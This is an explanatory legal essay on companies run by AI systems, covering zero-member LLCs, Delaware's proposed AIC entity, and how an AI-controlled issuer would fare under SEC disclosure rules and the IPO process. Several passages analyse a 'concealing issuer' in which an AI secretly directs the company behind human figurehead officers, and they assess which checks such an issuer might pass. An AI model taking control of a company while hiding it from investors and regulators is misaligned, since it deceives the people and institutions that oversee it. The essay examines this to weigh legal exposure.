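The debate began with *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), in which law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a limited liability company (LLC) with no members. He had simple businesses in mind, such as a network of vending machines whose software pays people in Bitcoin to restock them. An LLC suits this because its operating agreement, the contract that governs it, can leave decisions to almost anyone or anything. Under his proposal, a founder writes an agreement that requires the company to follow the software's decisions,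 and then withdraws.

LLC statutes are generally written for companies with at least one member, so Bayern also described a pair of LLCs that are each other's only member. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), a law professor at UCLA, doubted that a company with no members could last under the statutes Bayern cited, but thought the paired version would work. He then tried something similar with a Delaware corporation. Delaware requires directors to be human, but its statute lets a corporation's charter replace the board with another arrangement. LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose charter said it had no board and an LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the charter and later a tax report that named no director.

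Bayern saw few drawbacks in such companies, because an AI system can already do most of the same things through one cooperative human. Bayern (2019) later asked whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. LoPucki thought the difference mattered, because a human controller can go to prison or refuse to do something cruel. He wanted governments to prevent algorithmic companies but doubted they could, since founders can choose among competing states and countries that rarely check who controls a company. A 2021 law required companies to report their true owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

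Newer proposals keep a human or a conventional company as the owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp" that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. Every official act would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace the act to the company and its owners.

Delaware is considering a bill to test the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, a legal entity that an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state. An AIC would have a single owner, who would have to keep it adequately funded. It could operate only in a supervised trial and would have to tell the people it dealt with that it was a test entity without the state's endorsement.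 *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, says that an AIC would need no directors, executives or employees and that most trials could last no more than 24 months. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

Critics mainly ask who would pay for the harm an AIC caused. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the proposal has no overall plan for dealing with such harm (*‘Not putting brakes on’*). James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that AICs could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects more generally that new legal entities for AI could create "a personhood without persons", and argues that AI systems can take part in commerce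 without such entities.

An AI system may already be able to form a company, but the company would still have to persuade someone to invest. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports that the developers of an agent called Manfred claim it registered its own corporation, although nobody appears to have verified this.

### What LoPucki says about public companies

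In about three pages on public companies, LoPucki says he thinks a company without a board might find it difficult or impossible to sell shares, because investors expect prominent and reputable directors. An algorithm could still control a public company by owning most of the votes and persuading respectable people to serve as directors. He compares this to Facebook, where well-known executives joined the board even though Mark Zuckerberg held 55.9 percent of the votes and could remove any director.

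The comparison with Facebook is weaker than it looks, because Facebook's directors could question Zuckerberg and investors could sue him. LoPucki also expected algorithmic companies to turn to crime over time, lose any good reputation they had, and then need to hide that algorithms controlled them. He concluded that an algorithm could secretly control a public company only by committing securities fraud.

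Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not discuss selling shares, and an AIC with a single member could not have public shareholders. It might be able to sell bonds, but it would have no executives or directors to sign the registration statement. A more workable arrangement would be an ordinary public company that owned an AIC and let it run the business. The parent company's human directors would sign the registration statement.

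### Must an issuer disclose that an AI directs it?

SEC Rule 405 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. It does not specify who or what can hold that power, so on a literal reading an AI system could.

The disclosure requirements are narrower. Form S-1 requires an issuer to disclose information about its promoters, certain control persons, executive officers, and anyone who beneficially owns more than 5 percent of its voting shares. Executive officers include any person who makes policy for the company. These requirements all refer to persons, not software, and no item on the form expressly requires the issuer to disclose whether an AI system makes its decisions.

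Usually, however, a person or firm will be able to rewrite the system's instructions or replace it. Whoever can do so has the power to direct the company, even if they seldom use it, and the issuer would probably have to treat them as having control. LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity excludes this case because it covers only companies whose algorithm humans can no longer modify. Even a company that meets the definition would normally have had a human founder, whom it would have to name as a promoter if it went public within five years.

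An issuer that named all the right people could still mislead investors by leaving out the AI system. SEC Rule 408 requires a registration statement to include any further material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading. A prospectus that calls someone the chief executive and describes her career implies that she runs the company. If she only carries out the AI system's decisions, the description is a half-truth. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that half-truths can violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but pure silence cannot. Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that the rules require.

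The omission must also be material. An issuer could argue that investors care about profits, not how the company reaches its decisions, and that the officers legally made every decision because they signed the papers. But Imran Husain's nominee chief executives had signed papers too, and the judge in his case had little doubt that investors would want to know who really led the companies.

The line is harder to draw when officers use AI heavily but still think for themselves. Suppose a chief executive asks an AI system about every major decision. If she follows its advice nine times out of ten, but studies its reasoning and can explain why she rejected the tenth suggestion, she still runs the company. If she has never rejected a suggestion and cannot explain the company's strategy, a prospectus that calls her its leader is misleading. Failing to disclose the AI's role would very probably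 be a material omission in the second case and probably not in the first, though no court is known to have decided such a case.

LoPucki reaches a similar result by looking at share ownership. Since an algorithm is not a person, the rules would not require it to report its own stake. But if human nominees held the shares for it, they would be making a false statement if they claimed "sole voting power".

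### Two issuers at the same gates

Suppose two Delaware corporations sell business software, have paying customers and keep accurate accounts. At both, an AI system chooses the products, staff and spending, and the board can overrule it. The first, the open issuer, discloses this in its prospectus. The second, the concealing issuer, attributes these decisions to its human officers. The table gives a judgement on each issuer at six points in the process, with the level of confidence in brackets.

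| Gate | Closest earlier cases | Open issuer | Concealing issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing-system access | Husain's shells | Passes (high) | Passes (high) |
| Directors and officers | Husain's shells, American CryptoFed | Passes if it can recruit them (medium) | Passes on paper (high) |
| Auditor | American CryptoFed, Kubient | Probably passes (medium) | Probably passes (medium) |
| Staff comments | Coinbase, Movie Trailer Galaxy | Probably passes, slowly (medium) | Probably passes (medium) |
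| Underwriters | Kubient | Could go either way (low) | More likely to fail than at earlier gates (low) |
| Exchange listing | Shutdown listings, Kubient | Could go either way (low) | Could go either way (low) |

Getting access to EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, is the easiest step. Since September 2025, each individual who makes filings has needed a personal login, and most companies must appoint at least two people to administer their account. Someone with authority to act for the company must also sign the application before a notary. These rules help the SEC identify who submitted a document, but not who made the decisions described in it. Both issuers have human officers, so both should get access.

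Naming directors and officers is harder for the open issuer, because they accept personal liability for the registration statement. Under Section 11, a director can escape liability by showing that he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate. A director who had only trusted the AI system would struggle to show this. Large public companies typically paid directors $200,000 to $400,000 a year for four to eight meetings, and LoPucki expected algorithmic companies to recruit directors easily for this reason. At $200,000 each, three directors would cost $600,000 a year, a heavy expense for a company raising $14 million.

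State corporate law creates another difficulty, because directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests and, as LoPucki notes, generally may not simply follow a shareholder's orders. If the open issuer's prospectus said that the directors approved whatever the AI system proposed, they would come close to admitting that they had neglected their duty. The open issuer would therefore have good reason to give its board real oversight, and the more the directors exercised it, the less the AI would control the company. The concealing issuer's directors would be neglecting the same duty without admitting it. The form does not require them to prove that they think independently, and Husain's nominees passed this stage eight times.

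The open issuer might have trouble finding an auditor. American CryptoFed approached only one audit firm, which turned it down, although American CryptoFed also had unusual tokens and no proper accounts. An auditor would want executives who understood the business well enough to sign the management representation letter honestly. Detailed logs of the AI system's decisions might make the auditor's work easier. The concealing issuer's figures would pass the auditor's tests, but the auditor would also interview the managers and might notice that they could not explain their own transactions.

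SEC staff would probably send the open issuer long comment letters asking, for example, how often the board has overruled the system. The staff's letters to WeWork suggest that they would also challenge any claim about the system's abilities made without supporting figures. But under the SEC's 2025 policy statement, unusual management alone would probably not justify refusing acceleration. The open issuer would also supply the documents that American CryptoFed left out. It would probably get through, but this is only moderately certain because the staff have never reviewed such a company.

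An issuer that concealed its AI control would give the staff less to ask about. The staff came close to exposing Husain because the same shareholders appeared in several companies' filings, a pattern that a single company with real customers would not produce. But an employee, a customer or a former director could still report the company at any time, as people inside Kubient could have done.

The underwriters' decision is the hardest to predict, because they consider whether they can sell the shares as well as whether the disclosure is adequate. They share Section 11 liability but have a defence if they investigate reasonably, so they question the executives over several weeks, call customers, check the directors' backgrounds and obtain letters from the auditors and lawyers. If the issuer is open about being controlled by an AI, some banks might not want their names on the first such IPO,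 while a smaller bank might welcome the publicity.

If an issuer concealed that an AI controlled it, its officers would have to answer detailed questions about a strategy they had not chosen. American CryptoFed's Scott Moeller struggled to answer detailed questions under oath. Underwriters can miss false claims, as Kubient's did when selling its shares based on invented revenue. But Kubient's founder ran the company himself and could talk about it. None of the earlier cases involved figurehead executives in an underwritten IPO, so confidence in this assessment is low.

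Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require most listed companies to have a majority-independent board and an independent audit committee, though a newly public company has up to a year to comply fully. They can also refuse a company that meets their written standards. An exchange might worry about the open issuer's novelty, or might like the attention it would bring. The concealing issuer would need independent directors, who would either discover the arrangement or join in the deception. The SEC's allegations against Kubient's audit committee chair suggest that such directors would not necessarily expose it.

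Either issuer could avoid the last two gates by selling unlisted shares itself, but raising more than a small sum would then be harder.

### From formation to proceeds

The earlier cases suggest a range, in days, for the time from forming the company to receiving investors' money. The low estimate assumes a new company with simple accounts that moves through review as quickly as SpaceX did. The high estimate assumes a slow search for directors and advisers, a difficult first audit and a review as long as Coinbase's.

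| Stage | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Form the company, recruit people and get filing access | 14 | 90 |
| Audit the accounts and prepare the first draft | 30 | 180 |
| First draft to pricing | 73 | 174 |
| Wait for newer results or a better market | 0 | 28 |
| Pricing to receipt of the money | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 119 | 474 |

The range is therefore about four to 16 months. Forming the company takes little of this time, since Delaware would do it within an hour for $1,000, according to LoPucki. The 28-day wait is roughly how long Anthropic delayed its offering to show better results, and Anthropic closed its sale two days after pricing. The high case assumes that an underwriter agrees to take part. If none did, a conventional IPO could not go ahead.

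The low case is possible under the accounting rules. An audited balance sheet dated day 14 would be 103 days old at pricing on day 117, within the 134-day limit. But the company would have almost no history to show investors. According to WilmerHale's *2026 IPO Report* (2026), companies that went public in 2025 had median annual revenue of $18.7 million, and 63 percent were profitable. An AI-controlled issuer would normally need years to build such a business, unless an AI system took over an existing one.

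The high case would be especially awkward for a company that depended on a Delaware AIC. If the AIC began a 24-month trial on the day the parent company was formed, about two-thirds of the trial would pass before the offering raised any money. The parent company would then have to warn investors in its prospectus that Delaware might soon end the company's main way of operating.

### How much money is at stake

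The median IPO in 2025 raised $14.3 million, according to WilmerHale. The median had been $144.2 million between 2017 and 2021, and it fell because small offerings, many by foreign companies, became much more common. Underwriters of small IPOs often charge about 7 percent, which would be about $1 million for the median 2025 offering. The company would also pay lawyers and auditors, and would then have the continuing cost of public reporting.

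A median offering would also fall just short of the $15 million minimum that Nasdaq proposed in 2025 for some listings, unless outsiders already held some of the company's shares.

Private investors can supply far more than a typical IPO raises. Anthropic reportedly raised $65 billion privately before it submitted its draft registration statement. That is more than 4,500 times the median IPO and about 1.6 times the $41.0 billion that WilmerHale counts for all 198 IPOs of 2025. An AI-controlled company could therefore raise a large sum without the public markets if private investors trusted it as they trusted Anthropic. But those investors were backing human managers with a large and fast-growing business, so their investment is weak evidence about whether they would fund a company run by an AI system.

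Anthropic still went public, and its IPO raised more than the private round. So public investors can provide sums that even the best-funded private companies want, but very few issuers can attract that much.

### Should it avoid registration?

The main exempt routes are private sales under Regulation D, offshore sales under Regulation S, crowdfunding of up to $5 million a year, and Regulation A offerings of up to $75 million a year, which SEC staff also review.

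The best argument for a private sale is that the open issuer would have to persuade fewer people. One wealthy investor who likes the idea of an AI-controlled company could fund it within weeks. A conventional IPO needs many investors, as well as an auditor, an underwriter and an exchange, any one of which could stop the sale by refusing to take part. A private sale could also let the company avoid publishing details of its system that competitors might copy.

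But private investors can be more demanding than SEC staff. The staff ask whether a prospectus explains the AI system's role, while a venture capital fund also asks whether the system makes good decisions. Such funds often want a board seat and a veto over major spending. A company that accepted these terms might get its money quickly but would no longer be fully under the AI system's control.

Public shareholders usually interfere less than a few powerful private investors would, because each owns a small part of the company. Some issuers also give them little or no say. Snap, an example LoPucki mentions, sold non-voting shares in its 2017 IPO. A founder who wanted to keep an AI system in charge might therefore prefer public investors. Registration also lets the company use publicly traded shares to buy other businesses and pay employees, and shelf registration can make later share sales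 much faster.

These benefits matter more as a company grows. A new company that needs $14 million would usually do better to raise it privately, whether or not an AI system runs it. Registration makes more sense once the company has several years of results and needs more money than a few investors will provide. By then, the open issuer would have a record that underwriters and SEC staff could examine, which might persuade them more than a good explanation of how the system works.

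An issuer that conceals its AI control has less to gain from registration. Deceiving private investors is also fraud, but a public company must keep filing reports, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and quarterly ones. Each report that presented the figureheads as the real managers would contain another false statement that investors and prosecutors could use against them.
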